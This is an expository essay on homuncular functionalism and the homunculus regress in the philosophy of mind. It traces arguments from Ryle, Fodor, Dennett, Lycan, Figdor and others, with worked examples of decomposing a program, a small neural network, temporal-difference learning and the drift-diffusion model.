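# Homuncular functionalism and when dividing an agent into subagents explains anything

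## Why does explaining a mind by smaller minds look circular?

Homuncular functionalism is a view in the philosophy of mind that explains intelligence by treating a mind as a hierarchy of subsystems, each less intelligent than the one it helps make up, with plain mechanism at the bottom. Its defenders describe each subsystem as if it were a small agent with a task, such as a "recogniser" or a "planner", and call it a homunculus, from the Latin for "little man". The American philosophers Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan did much to develop the view from the late 1960s to the 1980s. Figdor rejects it in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, but calls it the most familiar framework for explaining the mind as part of nature.

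The name "homuncular functionalism" is an odd choice, because the little man in the head had long been a stock example of a bad explanation. In 1969, Dennett called the little man "a notorious non-solution to the problems of mind". Keil quotes this remark in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften* and observes that Dennett later became one of the firmest defenders of homunculi.

### The viewer behind the eyes

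The usual example is vision. Light enters the eye and makes a pattern on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Suppose a theorist adds that the brain displays this pattern on an inner screen, and that a little man watches the screen. The theory then runs into trouble as follows:

1. A person sees a tree because an image of the tree appears inside the head and an inner viewer looks at it.
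2. Looking at an image is a case of seeing, so the inner viewer can see.
3. Seeing requires an inner image and an inner viewer, so the inner viewer needs an image inside his own head and a second viewer to look at it.
4. The second viewer can see as well, so he needs a third, and so on without end.

Step 3 assumes that the theory is meant to explain all seeing. A theorist could reject this assumption by claiming that inner viewers see in a quite different way from people, but would then have to explain how inner viewers see.

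Keil describes how Johannes Kepler made this mistake in the early seventeenth century. Kepler asked why we see things upright when the image on the retina is upside down, and at first guessed that a second lens somewhere in the eye turned the image back. But the image's orientation matters only to someone who looks at it, and nobody behind the retina is looking at it. Keil would prefer to speak of a pattern of irradiation on the retina, because a picture is by its nature something for somebody to see.

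René Descartes warned his readers not to imagine eyes in the brain that look at the retinal images, according to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014). Yet he also suggested that the soul could look at these images, so his account still had an inner viewer.

### Following rules and tying shoes

The same pattern turns up in accounts of intelligent action. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because the agent first considers a rule for acting and then applies it. But considering a rule is itself something people do cleverly or stupidly. If its cleverness had to come from an earlier act of considering, "no intelligent act, practical or theoretical, could ever begin". Ryle compared this to credit, since nobody could borrow money if nobody had any.

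Ryle asked his audience to imagine a good chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim suits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle's other case, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Adding more premises of this kind only gives him more statements to accept, when he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

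Ryle's second argument comes closer to homunculi. The doctrine he opposed needs a go-between to turn the rule into movement. This go-between must understand rules, as thought does, and also move the body, which thought supposedly cannot do. So the theorist must split it into a part that contemplates, a part that executes and a part that reconciles the two, and the reconciling part must then be split in the same way. The division makes no progress because each new go-between has to do the old one's entire job.

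Ryle concluded that the theorist should stop looking for the extra inner act. Someone who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, just as a tidy room has no extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

Fodor defended inner rules with a deliberately ridiculous version of the story. In Fodor (1968), *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, a little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When a person intends to tie her shoes, he fetches the volume called *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand and presses the button labeled with that instruction, and wheels, cogs, levers and hydraulics move the hand. He works through the instructions until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

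A little man who can read, understand an instruction and find the right button already has a good deal of unexplained intelligence. Fodor replied that the explanation was in the list of instructions, and that the little man was only "a representative pro tem", a stand-in for mechanisms that no psychologist could yet describe. This seems right but incomplete. The list can be wrong about the order in which people do things, so it is a real claim about how they tie their shoes, but it leaves unexplained how the instructions are read.

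Fodor also imagined the little man calling a shop foreman in charge of grasping laces. The foreman supervises workers who search the input for traces of shoelace or flex the fingers of the left hand. These jobs require far less intelligence than tying a shoe, and Dennett and Lycan later based their answer to the regress on that difference.

Fodor did see some value in Ryle's argument, and used it to limit what inner instructions could contain. If speaking Latin well needed different instructions from speaking Latin, speaking it well in a good way would need yet another set, and so on forever.

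### Three different complaints

People who object to the little man often combine three complaints: the explanation never ends, it repeats what it was meant to explain, and it uses mental words where they do not belong. These complaints are separate, so answering one may not answer the others.

An infinite regress is a serious fault only if someone has to reach its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example that every whole number has a successor, a regress that troubles hardly anyone. Passmore (1961), in *The Infinite Regress*, contrasted two claims. The first is that every event has a cause, which still lets an enquirer find the cause of a fire and stop there. The second is that nobody can know an event happened without knowing its cause. An enquirer could then never know that the fire happened, because she would first have to know its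 cause, and before that the cause of that cause, without end.

Passmore applied the distinction to Ryle. The claim that clever thinking comes before every clever act is a psychological hypothesis that observation could refute, but by itself it starts no regress. The regress starts when the theorist adds that the earlier thinking makes the act clever, and that this thinking gets its own cleverness in the same way.

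An endless chain can explain each of its members and still leave something unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. The chain explains where each person got the bag, but not why there is a bag to pass along. An infinite nest of viewers would likewise explain each viewer's sight without explaining why there is any sight at all. Heads are also finite, which is a separate reason to doubt that one could contain an infinite nest.

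The serious charge is repetition, and it applies from the start. As Passmore put it, "it is the first step in the regress that counts". The explanation fails because it is, in the respect that matters, "of the same form as what it explains". Descartes's soul, for example, looks at the pictures without any need for a second soul, yet we know no more about seeing than we did before. Ending the series therefore doesn't fix the explanation. Keil states the charge without relying on an infinite series, saying that a theorist who promises to explain an ability cannot do so merely by finding a part of the system with that same ability.

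This objection can show that an explanation fails, but not that the things it invokes do not exist. Passmore made this point against the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had read Ryle as trying to prove that there are no acts of will. Ryle's regress could show only that such acts do not explain the difference between voluntary and involuntary behaviour. Similarly, the argument about the inner screen leaves open whether the brain contains patterns that resemble pictures.

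The complaint about words comes from the British philosopher Anthony Kenny, who in 1971 gave the name "homunculus fallacy" to "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". He had in mind psychologists, physiologists and computer experts who write that brains or electrical systems see, decide or know. He was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be called sighted or blind, conscious or unconscious. Kenny conceded that misusing a word is not strictly a fallacy, since it is not an argument, but he thought it led people to infer fallaciously that whatever is true of a person is true of the person's brain. Keil doubts that anybody reasons this way, since we do not infer that fuel tanks roll from the fact that cars roll.

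Kenny's complaint can apply where the charge of repetition doesn't, and vice versa. Fodor's little man is human enough to read, so Fodor doesn't misuse the word "read", but his story still leaves reading unexplained. A doctor who says that a patient's brain "remembers" the injury may break Kenny's rule without trying to explain memory.

The force of the complaint about words depends on what the speaker means by them. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker revived it in 2003 as the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole animal. As Balderas Rosas explains, even they allow that a scientist can escape the charge by using a word in a derived, extended, merely homonymous or metaphorical sense. Keil thinks the critic can rest the case on the regress and leave open the hard question of which things can properly be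 said to think. The regress looks like the better objection, because a theorist who is proposing a new usage will not be persuaded by a rule about ordinary usage, but he still has to show that he has explained something.

### Capacities, stances and agents

A *capacity* is something a system can do, such as recognise faces or add numbers. A *decomposition* describes the system as parts whose organised activity produces what the whole does. For example, an engineer might explain how a calculator multiplies by describing the parts that shift digits and the parts that add them. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its role in a system, meaning its causes and effects. On this view, a brain and a machine could share a belief if states in both played the right roles.

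*Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. A repairman takes the *physical stance* and works out the result from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone redesigning the machine takes the *design stance*, assuming that each part will do its job and following the program. An opponent takes the *intentional stance*, crediting the machine with goals and information about the board and asking what the most rational move would be.

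The shortcuts can fail. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, pointed out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, predicting its behavior requires physics. The intentional stance is riskier still, because it fails whenever the system is badly designed for its goals.

Predicting behaviour by assuming intelligence also leaves that intelligence unexplained, even when the prediction is correct. Dennett wrote that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction would be just as safe for any Martians we could talk to, so it doesn't explain how human beings multiply. Dennett saw the same problem whenever a scientist calls an event in the brain a signal or a command. A signal needs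 a reader, so the scientist has taken out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence. He wrote that "there a little man is concealed" until the scientist repays the loan by explaining the reader's work without assuming a reader.

Keil finds such a loan in the work of David Marr, a pioneer of computational theories of vision. Marr described how the visual system turns the pattern on the retina into a sketch of its geometry and then, through a further stage, into a description of solid objects in space. Keil objects that Marr never says who receives the description.

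An *agent*, in the sense that fits Dennett's intentional stance, is a system whose behaviour one can predict by crediting it with goals and information about its situation. A *subagent* is a part of an agent that is itself described as an agent, with goals that may differ from those of the whole. Plato's image of the soul as a charioteer with one obedient horse and one wild one includes subagents, as does Sigmund Freud's division of the mind into ego, id and superego, which he likened to parties in a civil war. A homunculus need not have separate goals. For example, one can fully describe the task of a part that detects edges without supposing that the part has any goal the whole lacks.

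Usage of "subagent" varies, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007), in *Beyond persons*, use it for explanations in terms of an agent's inner machinery, whether or not the machinery has goals. They also argue that such explanations depend on a description of the whole agent. Their example is a simulated creature, evolved by Randall Beer, that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer analysed its workings in great detail, but he needed the description of the whole creature, as catching one shape and avoiding the other, to know what those workings had to explain.

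We can also look for such parts in artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the previous layer and computes its *activation*, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where w₁, …, wₙ are numbers called weights, b is a constant and f is a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps to reduce the network's errors on its training task. Programmers choose the layout but usually do not give each unit a job, so anyone who calls a group of units a "planner" needs evidence. One way to get it is to set an activation to a chosen value while the network runs and observe what changes in the output.

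The homunculus leaves two questions, whether the thing under study is a brain or a network. The first is whether a theorist can divide a mind into smaller agents without assuming the intelligence he set out to explain. The second is what anyone learns by finding smaller agents in a system if somebody can find them in every system. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards clams and thermostats, and he quoted an electrician who took it towards lightning.

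## How does homuncular functionalism end the regress?

The series of inner viewers never ends because each viewer has the same job as the one before. Homuncular functionalists keep the inner agents but give each of them less to do, until the jobs are so small that a simple machine can do them.

### Giving the little man less to do

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in this way in a 1961 chapter of the collection *Sensory Communication*. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes his main point, that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Attneave allowed a series of homunculi, one inside another, provided that each had "an outer layer of functions not contained in the next smaller one". If the outermost homunculus has n functions and each step inward removes at least one, the series can contain at most n homunculi.

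Attneave also suggested what the small homunculi might be. He thought that for any behaviour, at least one neuron must "decide" whether to start it, based on activity in the sense organs and other neurons. A brain could then have as many homunculi as it has coherent patterns of behaviour.

Nizami thinks Attneave's proposal fails because neurons lie side by side and cannot sit inside one another, and because a homunculus is by definition as capable as the agent that houses it, so Attneave has only redefined the word. The first objection seems to confuse physical nesting with the nesting of tasks. Nizami himself describes an army division whose companies contain platoons on the organisation chart, although the soldiers stand next to one another on the parade ground. He is right about the usual meaning of "homunculus", but the regress depended on that meaning, and Attneave was offering another.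 More seriously, Attneave left the neuron's "decision" unexplained.

In 1968, Fodor proposed a rule for when the analysis can stop. The little man's instructions must make "no reference to unanalyzed psychological processes" (quoted in Figdor). A theory of shoe-tying is therefore unfinished while it still contains an unanalyzed instruction such as "recognise the lace".

### Armies of idiots

In a 1975 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) turned these suggestions into a general requirement for psychology. Economists can take intelligence for granted. They explain the law of supply and demand by assuming that people know what they want and buy as cheaply as they can. Psychologists cannot make that assumption, because they have to explain how there come to be creatures that know what they want.

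Dennett's model of a good explanation was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which explains why a bird's wing suits flight without assuming a designer. Behaviourist psychologists hoped that the "law of effect", which says that an animal repeats responses that bring rewards, would explain learned behaviour equally well. Dennett agreed that this law assumes no intelligence, but he thought it too weak. An animal that learns only this way, which he called a Skinnerian creature after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, has to try an action in the world before a reward can strengthen it. But people and monkeys can often pick out a good action in advance.

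Dennett supposed that some animals carry an "inner environment" that strengthens or weakens possible actions before the animals perform them. It needs no understanding because it sorts actions by physical features alone, and natural selection favours the animals in which this sorting happens to pick out useful actions.

That proposal builds intelligence up from mechanism, but a programmer in artificial intelligence starts with a task that seems to need intelligence, such as understanding questions in English, and works down. The programmer first draws a flow chart of "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". Each box is a homunculus, because the chart specifies what it does but not how. The programmer then draws a further chart for each box, with less clever homunculi in it, and continues until a machine can do what remains. To *discharge* a homunculus, in Dennett's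 term, is to replace it with many parts, organized to do its work, that each need less intelligence, and eventually with parts that need none.

Attneave's account leaves a single, smaller homunculus at each step, whereas Dennett's divides a homunculus into several others, so that no one part needs to have most of the whole's intelligence.

Dennett also held that if the program works, we can be certain that "all homunculi have been discharged from the theory", because a computer carries out only the steps it has been given and a missing step would stop the program. This is a good argument that some arrangement of simple parts can do the task, but it doesn't show that human brains use the same arrangement.

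### Three conditions

Figdor finds three conditions in this tradition, and illustrates the first two with a passage from Lycan:

1. The parts' tasks must differ from the task of the whole. In Lycan's words, they must not "simply parrot the intelligent capacities being explained".
2. The parts' tasks must be simpler. The homunculi work as a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented".
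3. The theorist must repeat the step until the remaining parts need no intelligence at all.

A theory can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose someone explains face recognition by a team of inner recognisers, each of whom knows the faces of one family. Each member has a smaller job than the team, but the job is still recognising faces. Someone who explains good chess by an inner mathematician who proves theorems about the board has found a different task, but it is no simpler. Simplifying the task at each step does not guarantee an end either, since the series 1, ½, ¼, … keeps getting smaller without reaching zero, so the theorist must also show that the decomposition reaches a bottom level.

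### A program taken apart

Suppose a program receives the list 14, 3, 27, 9 and the question "How far apart are the largest and smallest numbers?" It prints "They are 24 apart." A theorist could analyze the program as follows, dividing one component into smaller ones at each level.

| Level | Parts | What the theorist has discharged | What the theorist still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An answerer | Nothing | Understanding the question, working out the answer and stating it |
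| 2 | A reader that turns the question into the command RANGE, a calculator that obeys the command, and a reporter that puts the result into a sentence | Any single part that both understands English and calculates | Recognising the question; knowing how to find a range |
| 3 | Inside the calculator: a largest-finder, a smallest-finder and a subtractor | Knowing what a range is | Finding the largest number in a list |
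| 4 | Inside the largest-finder: a fetcher that supplies the next number, a keeper that holds one number, and a comparator that picks the larger of two | Surveying a whole list | Picking the larger of two numbers; working in a fixed order |
| 5 | Inside the comparator: switches that respond to pairs of binary digits | Any grasp of size | Only that the switches obey the laws of physics |

At level 4, the keeper starts with 14. The fetcher supplies 3, the comparator selects 14, and the keeper retains it. The fetcher then supplies 27, which replaces 14, and finally 9, which does not replace 27. The list has run out, so the largest-finder outputs 27. The comparator runs n − 1 times for a list of n numbers, or three times here. No part ever processes the whole list at once. A clock that triggers the parts in turn can maintain the fixed order.

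The comparator doesn't have to know anything about numbers to find the larger of two. In binary notation, 27 is 11011 and 14 is 01110. The comparator starts from the left and stops at the first place where the digits differ, and the number with the 1 in that place is the larger. A single switch can test one pair of digits, a and b. It turns on when a − b is at least 1, which happens only when a is 1 and b is 0. A second switch tests b − a in the same way. If neither turns on, the comparator moves to the next pair.

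The switch contains no statement about which numbers are larger, and every such theory needs parts like this at some level. Dennett gave the reason in another essay in *Brainstorms*. If the brain stored everything it knew as sentences, it would need a mechanism to find the relevant ones and draw conclusions from them, and this mechanism would need information about what follows from what. If that information were also stored as sentences, the mechanism would need another mechanism to find and use them, and the regress would start again, as it did for Lewis Carroll's pupil. The brain must therefore hold at least some of its information in the way its parts work.

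The table follows only one branch of the tree. The smallest-finder and the subtractor are just as easy to divide, but the difficulty of dividing the reader depends on which sentences the program must accept. If the program accepts only one sentence, the reader can compare the input letter by letter with a stored copy. This explains how a machine matches a sentence, but not how anyone understands English. A program that could also handle "What's the spread?" and "Are these numbers close together?" would need a far larger tree under the reader, and a theorist who has drawn only the easy branches has not yet explained the hard ones.

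Still, the reader does leave less work for the parts that come after it, since the calculator receives the command RANGE and doesn't need to understand English. Dennett generalized this point to perception. A raw pattern on the retina needs a sophisticated interpreter, but the more interpretation a representation already contains, the less its user has to do. This partly answers Keil's complaint that Marr's theory of vision leaves nobody to receive the final description of the scene. A later part of the brain could receive it and do much less with it than an inner viewer would, though the theorist still has to say what that part does.

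### Lycan on what minds are

Attneave, Fodor and Dennett had mainly described a way of explaining minds. Lycan, who gave homuncular functionalism its name, turned it into a claim about what minds are. In two 1981 papers and his book *Consciousness* (1987), he treated a person as something like an institution, with real departments that contain smaller departments.

His main example was a device that recognises faces, whose details he made up. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, retells it. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or facing forward. An analyser then codes the features, and a librarian compares the code with stored ones. If the librarian finds a match, it passes the attached name to a "public relations officer", which sets off the movements of speech.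 One level down, the analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains chemicals that react to light.

Lycan drew two lessons from such cases. The first is that purpose comes in degrees. He held that natural selection gives a psychological capacity its purpose, so we naturally say the face recogniser is *for* recognising faces. This description fits the scanner less well and hardly fits the chemicals at all. Since purpose fades gradually at lower levels, the theorist does not have to find a point where homunculi end and mere mechanism begins.

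Lycan's other lesson is that "function" and "structure" are relative to a level. The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has its own function, coding the squares, and the light meter is part of the structure that performs that function. A middle manager is likewise a boss to some people and a subordinate to others. Lycan thought the same pattern held throughout nature, from organisms down to molecules, and that psychology occupied some of its upper levels.

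Earlier functionalists used only one level. Hilary Putnam, for instance, proposed that two creatures share a mental state when they are in the same state of the same abstract computing machine. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, point out that Dennett never required this. A second program could answer the question about the list by sorting the numbers and subtracting the first from the last. It has no part that finds the largest number, but someone who takes the intentional stance could credit both programs with the same information and the same goal. But if the parts are as real as Lycan thought, the two programs differ importantly, and investigators have to look inside a system to learn which parts it has.

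Johnson doubts that Lycan's homunculi belong among the levels of nature. A cell and the molecules that make it up are different physical things, but "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "segment of DNA" are different descriptions of the same piece of material. Johnson thinks that a psychological capacity is related to neurons in this second way. A theorist can break the capacity into subcapacities, as the philosopher Robert Cummins recommended, without ever arriving at a neuron. To connect the capacity to neurons, someone has to identify the physical parts that carry out the subcapacities, as biologists did when they identified the pumper of blood with the heart.

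This objection does not refute the three conditions, but it makes the last step harder than Lycan's picture suggests. The table above has the same break between levels 4 and 5. Engineers choose circuits to fit the tasks, so the break is easy to miss there, but nobody chose neurons to fit a psychologist's flow chart.

Lycan (1991), in *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP*, applied the view to artificial neural networks, also called connectionist networks or parallel distributed processing (PDP). The conditions that Figdor quotes from this paper concern what the parts do and how much talent they need, not whether anybody planned them. So the fact that no programmer draws a flow chart for a network doesn't rule out homunculi in it.

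A tiny network shows how the two can fit together. Let f(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three units of this kind can find the larger of any two numbers:

max(a, b) = f(a − b) + f(b) − f(−b)

With a = 27 and b = 14, the units give 13, 14 and 0, and the total is 27. With the inputs swapped, they give 0, 27 and 0, and the total is again 27. One unit measures how far a exceeds b, and the other two pass b along. None of them does the whole network's task of picking the larger number. This network could replace the comparator in the table, but it has only three units, and someone chose their weights by hand. Lycan's conditions don't guarantee that a large trained network will divide so neatly.

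### Dennett changes his mind about neurons

In Dennett's original version, neurons were the idiots at the bottom. Dennett (2013), in *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, traced this to his early enthusiasm for Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model neuron. Some of its inputs push it towards firing and others against, and it fires when the balance reaches a threshold. The switch that tests a − b is one such neuron. McCulloch and Pitts had proved that networks of these neurons could in principle carry out any computation, which made it tempting to treat the brain as a computer and the neuron as its basic switch. By 2013, Dennett thought this was a drastic oversimplification and described a real neuron as "a little agent with an agenda".

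In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) concluded that he had "stopped the finite regress of homunculi at least one step too early". Computer designers give each circuit its electricity regardless of how useful its work is. Neurons, however, descend from single cells that had to find their own energy and raw materials. Dennett proposed that neurons still compete for these, and that the winners are the cells that gain the most influence in the brain's networks.

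He also regretted calling the homunculi a "committee", because the word suggests an orderly bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting. He had doubts about "machine" too, though he still thought a machine could replace a neuron. He did not think individual neurons were conscious, arguing that if they were, athlete's foot would be too.

One piece of evidence Dennett offered in 2013 was the brain's ability to reorganise itself. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, and the areas of cortex that had represented the two fingers separately soon shrank, which freed tissue for other uses. After he removed the stitches, the areas returned to roughly their earlier size. Dennett asked why neurons change functions so readily, and suggested that a neuron without a function stops receiving chemicals it needs and eventually dies. This would explain the result, but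 so might a simpler rule, without competing agents, that active connections strengthen and idle ones weaken. Dennett called his idea "very speculative" and said he would be thrilled if 20 percent of it was right.

The contrast with computers may also be weaker than Dennett thought. *questioning computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that programmers can simulate competition and have done so for decades with genetic algorithms, which make candidate solutions compete and keep the best. Dennett granted that programs might bid against one another for processing time, but he regarded this as an orderly queue, not a struggle for life. Either way, competition is a reason to stop picturing the mind as a bureaucracy, but it doesn't undermine the method of dividing a mind into simpler parts.

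In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which Gessell and De Brigard quote at length, Dennett still expected the division of an agent into subagents to end in parts that a machine could replace. But he now looked for those parts inside the neuron, among motor proteins and microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. These, he wrote, "really are motiveless automata". He had come to see the neuron itself as a Skinnerian creature, the kind of simple learner that his 1975 essay had placed early in the evolution of intelligence.

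### Do the two hierarchies meet?

Gessell and De Brigard argue that this revision creates a bigger problem for Dennett than he realised. A psychologist working from the top down divides remembering into encoding and retrieving, then divides these further. If neurons were just switches, they could perform whatever functions this analysis ended with. But if neurons have goals, a scientist working from the bottom up has to describe them in terms of those goals, such as repairing themselves, obtaining energy and predicting the signals they will receive. Descriptions of groups of neurons build on these, and they need not match the functions the psychologist identified.

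Gessell and De Brigard give the example of a network that, on the best bottom-up account, predicts whether some property P is present. A complete top-down division of memory might never mention P. The network would then match none of the division's components, even though it was active whenever the person remembered something. A neuroscientist recording this activity would not know whether to interpret it as encoding a memory or predicting P. Since much of cognitive neuroscience consists of looking for the brain's encoders and retrievers, Gessell and De Brigard think the whole enterprise may rest on a mistaken assumption.

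The new picture of neurons draws on findings from biology. Neurons exchange signals through direct channels called gap junctions as well as through synapses. They can also release chemicals into the surrounding space, which affects a whole circuit at once, and a single neuron seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus. These findings are evidence against the view that a neuron is a simple switch, but they do not show that neurons have goals, because a complicated mechanism can lack goals just as a simple one can.

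The paper also shows only that a mismatch is possible, since P doesn't stand for an actual property and the network is imaginary. De Brigard later stated the conclusion more strongly in *Remembering Dan*, writing that Dennett's extension of the intentional stance to neurons would jeopardise "the very possibility of the hierarchical decomposition" that homuncular functionalism needs.

The philosophy journal teorema (2018) printed a comment by Dennett in the same issue as the paper. One reply consistent with his other writings is that a neuron can be an agent and still be very stupid. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), he compared the brain of the architect Antoni Gaudí to a colony of termites that builds a castle without a leader, and called each neuron "more clueless than termites or ants". If so, intelligence still falls at every step down from the person to neurons and then to their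 proteins, and the regress still ends.

This reply does not address the problem of the property P, which concerns what neurons aim at rather than how clever they are. An example from Dennett's 2013 talk is more helpful. People in New York can always find sushi or gefilte fish, although no state office ensures the supply. Traders may want only to make a living, so none of them need have the goal of keeping the city supplied with fish. An economist can still explain the supply by showing how customers' payments connect it to what traders do want. Similarly, a neuroscientist might accept that a network predicts P and then show how the brain's chemical rewards make predicting P useful for remembering. The two hierarchies would then connect even though their boxes did not match one to one. But someone would have to work out that connection for each capacity, and Dennett's account of what rewards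 neurons get, and what they use them for, is still too sketchy to do so for even one.

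## Must the parts be simpler than the whole, and does the regress really end?

Homuncular functionalists require each part of a mind to have a different task from the whole and to need less intelligence to do it, with the lowest-level parts needing none. Some critics think this is too strict, because a part can have the same capacity as the whole, or be more intelligent, and still explain something. Others think no theory can meet the requirement, because even the lowest-level part needs somebody to understand what it is doing.

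### Clever parts

Freud's theory breaks the rule that parts must be simpler. If a man keeps forgetting a colleague's name, a Freudian might say that an unconscious part of his mind recognises the name as painful and keeps it from him. This part is at least as shrewd as the man. Margolis (1980), in *The Trouble with Homunculus Theories*, put Freud, Noam Chomsky and Fodor among the theorists who give the parts much the same range of mental states as the person. According to Figdor, Margolis saw no reason to rule out such theories in advance. Many psychologists have rejected Freud's theory, but not because it gave the unconscious too much intelligence.

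The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the same issue in a 1982 paper, *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* Nizami quotes his answer that a smart homunculus might explain why someone now sees the page in front of her, but not what seeing is. Sober also imagined an organism that digests partly because parasites inside it digest. Cows are a real example, since microbes in their stomachs break down grass. Pointing to the microbes explains how cows live on grass, but not what digestion is in either cows or microbes.

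Whether a theorist may give a part the same capacity as the whole depends on the question. An explanation of why a particular man forgot a particular name can appeal to a part of him that recognises names, but an explanation of how anything recognises a name must also explain how that part does it.

Figdor rejects the rule altogether, because scientists often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and to its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do, and a machine lifts boxes with an engine whose camshaft lifts valve covers. The string explanation is informative because the string's vibration consists of its molecules moving back and forth together. She also borrows Sober's claim that planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate, but this example is weaker. Nuclei spin in all directions, so their spins nearly cancel out, and an astronomer would explain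 a planet's rotation by the motion of the gas and dust it formed from.

Her best psychological example is temporal-difference learning, a model of how animals learn to predict rewards. Sutton and Barto proposed it in 1981 and meant it to apply to whole animals and also to "adaptive elements" inside them, such as groups of neurons. The learner gives each situation s a value V(s), which estimates the reward to come. When s leads to a new situation s′ and a reward r, the learner corrects the estimate:

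V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ sets how heavily later rewards count. Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and then food worth 1 arrives. Let α be ½, let γ be 1, and let every value start at 0. After the first round, the tone has a value of ½ and the light still has 0. In the second round, the light's value rises to ¼ because the tone that follows it already has some value, and the tone's value rises to ¾. With practice, the animal expects food as soon as the light comes on. Two decades later, Suri and Schultz used the model to simulate patterns of activity in real neurons.

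If a dog and a group of its neurons both follow this rule, Figdor sees no reason to insist that only the dog predicts. This seems right, and it isn't circular, because the rule consists of adding, subtracting and multiplying, which don't require a smaller predictor. But Dennett also wanted explanations to end in steps like these. We can safely say that both the dog and the neurons predict because the rule lets us explain predicting without using the word "predict".

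Figdor argues more generally that an explanation that repeats a capacity is incomplete until someone says more about the capacity, but it need not be circular. She offers two conditions to replace those of the homuncular functionalists, and illustrates both with rotation. The first is *familiarity*. People already have some idea of rotation from spinning tops, ballerinas and drills. The second is *objective constraints*. Physicists can use the equations of angular momentum to tell what is rotating from what isn't, even among things as different as planets and ballerinas.

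We are familiar with mental capacities from our own case, and Figdor thinks that mathematical models of behaviour now supply the constraints. A diagram of boxes and arrows can't supply them by itself, because it doesn't specify what behaviour would reveal each box. An artificial neural network can't either, because people use such networks for many purposes besides modelling minds, and nothing inside the network determines whether it represents a mental process.

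Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. An experimenter might show someone an unclear picture and ask her to press one key for a house and another for a face. In the model, a running total x starts at 0 and changes by v dt + s dW in each short time dt, where v is the strength of the evidence and s dW is random noise. She answers correctly if x reaches a threshold a before it reaches −a, and wrongly otherwise. It follows that:

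error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

With v and s both equal to 1, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from about 12 percent to about 2 percent, but the average decision takes two and a half times as long. People show the same kind of trade-off when experimenters ask them to be accurate instead of quick.

Researchers have also applied the model to fruit flies, to find out whether a genetic flaw that affects humans too changes how the flies decide. Figdor calls the constraint objective because nobody could know beforehand that the model would fit flies. But a fly is a whole animal, so the example extends decision-making to another species, not to the parts of an animal.

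Fitting the equation isn't enough either. A pollen grain drifting in a slow current between two walls, jostled by water molecules, follows the same equation but decides nothing. Figdor grants that words may change their meaning when scientists extend a model to a new domain. She could add that x must respond to evidence about something, which would exclude the pollen grain. The theorist would then have to explain what makes a signal evidence, since the equation doesn't define that.

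Figdor asks what would be missing if, at every level where a model ascribes a capacity, we could explain mechanistically how the things at that level have it. Nothing would be missing, but a head has a finite number of levels, so if some of its parts make decisions, there must be a lowest level at which parts do so. An explanation of how those parts decide has to use parts that don't decide. Her standard therefore requires the discharge that Dennett demands. Discharge doesn't eliminate the capacity it explains, since a dog still predicts after we explain how it does so, and it is therefore compatible with her objection that explanation "does not require elimination".

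She and Sober have refuted the claim that the parts must be less talented than the whole at every step. Talent can stay level for several steps, or rise as it does in Freud, as long as the division eventually reaches parts that have none.

### Can part of a brain believe something?

Figdor allows that parts of people might have mental capacities in the full sense. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, hold that saying so makes no sense. They point out that a clock's fusee doesn't keep time and an aeroplane's engines don't fly. They accept some mental words for parts of the body, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But they think that to believe, see or know something, a creature must be able to behave in ways that would show it. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa may toddle over to look for it and look nonplussed if it has gone,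 but her brain can't do either of these things.

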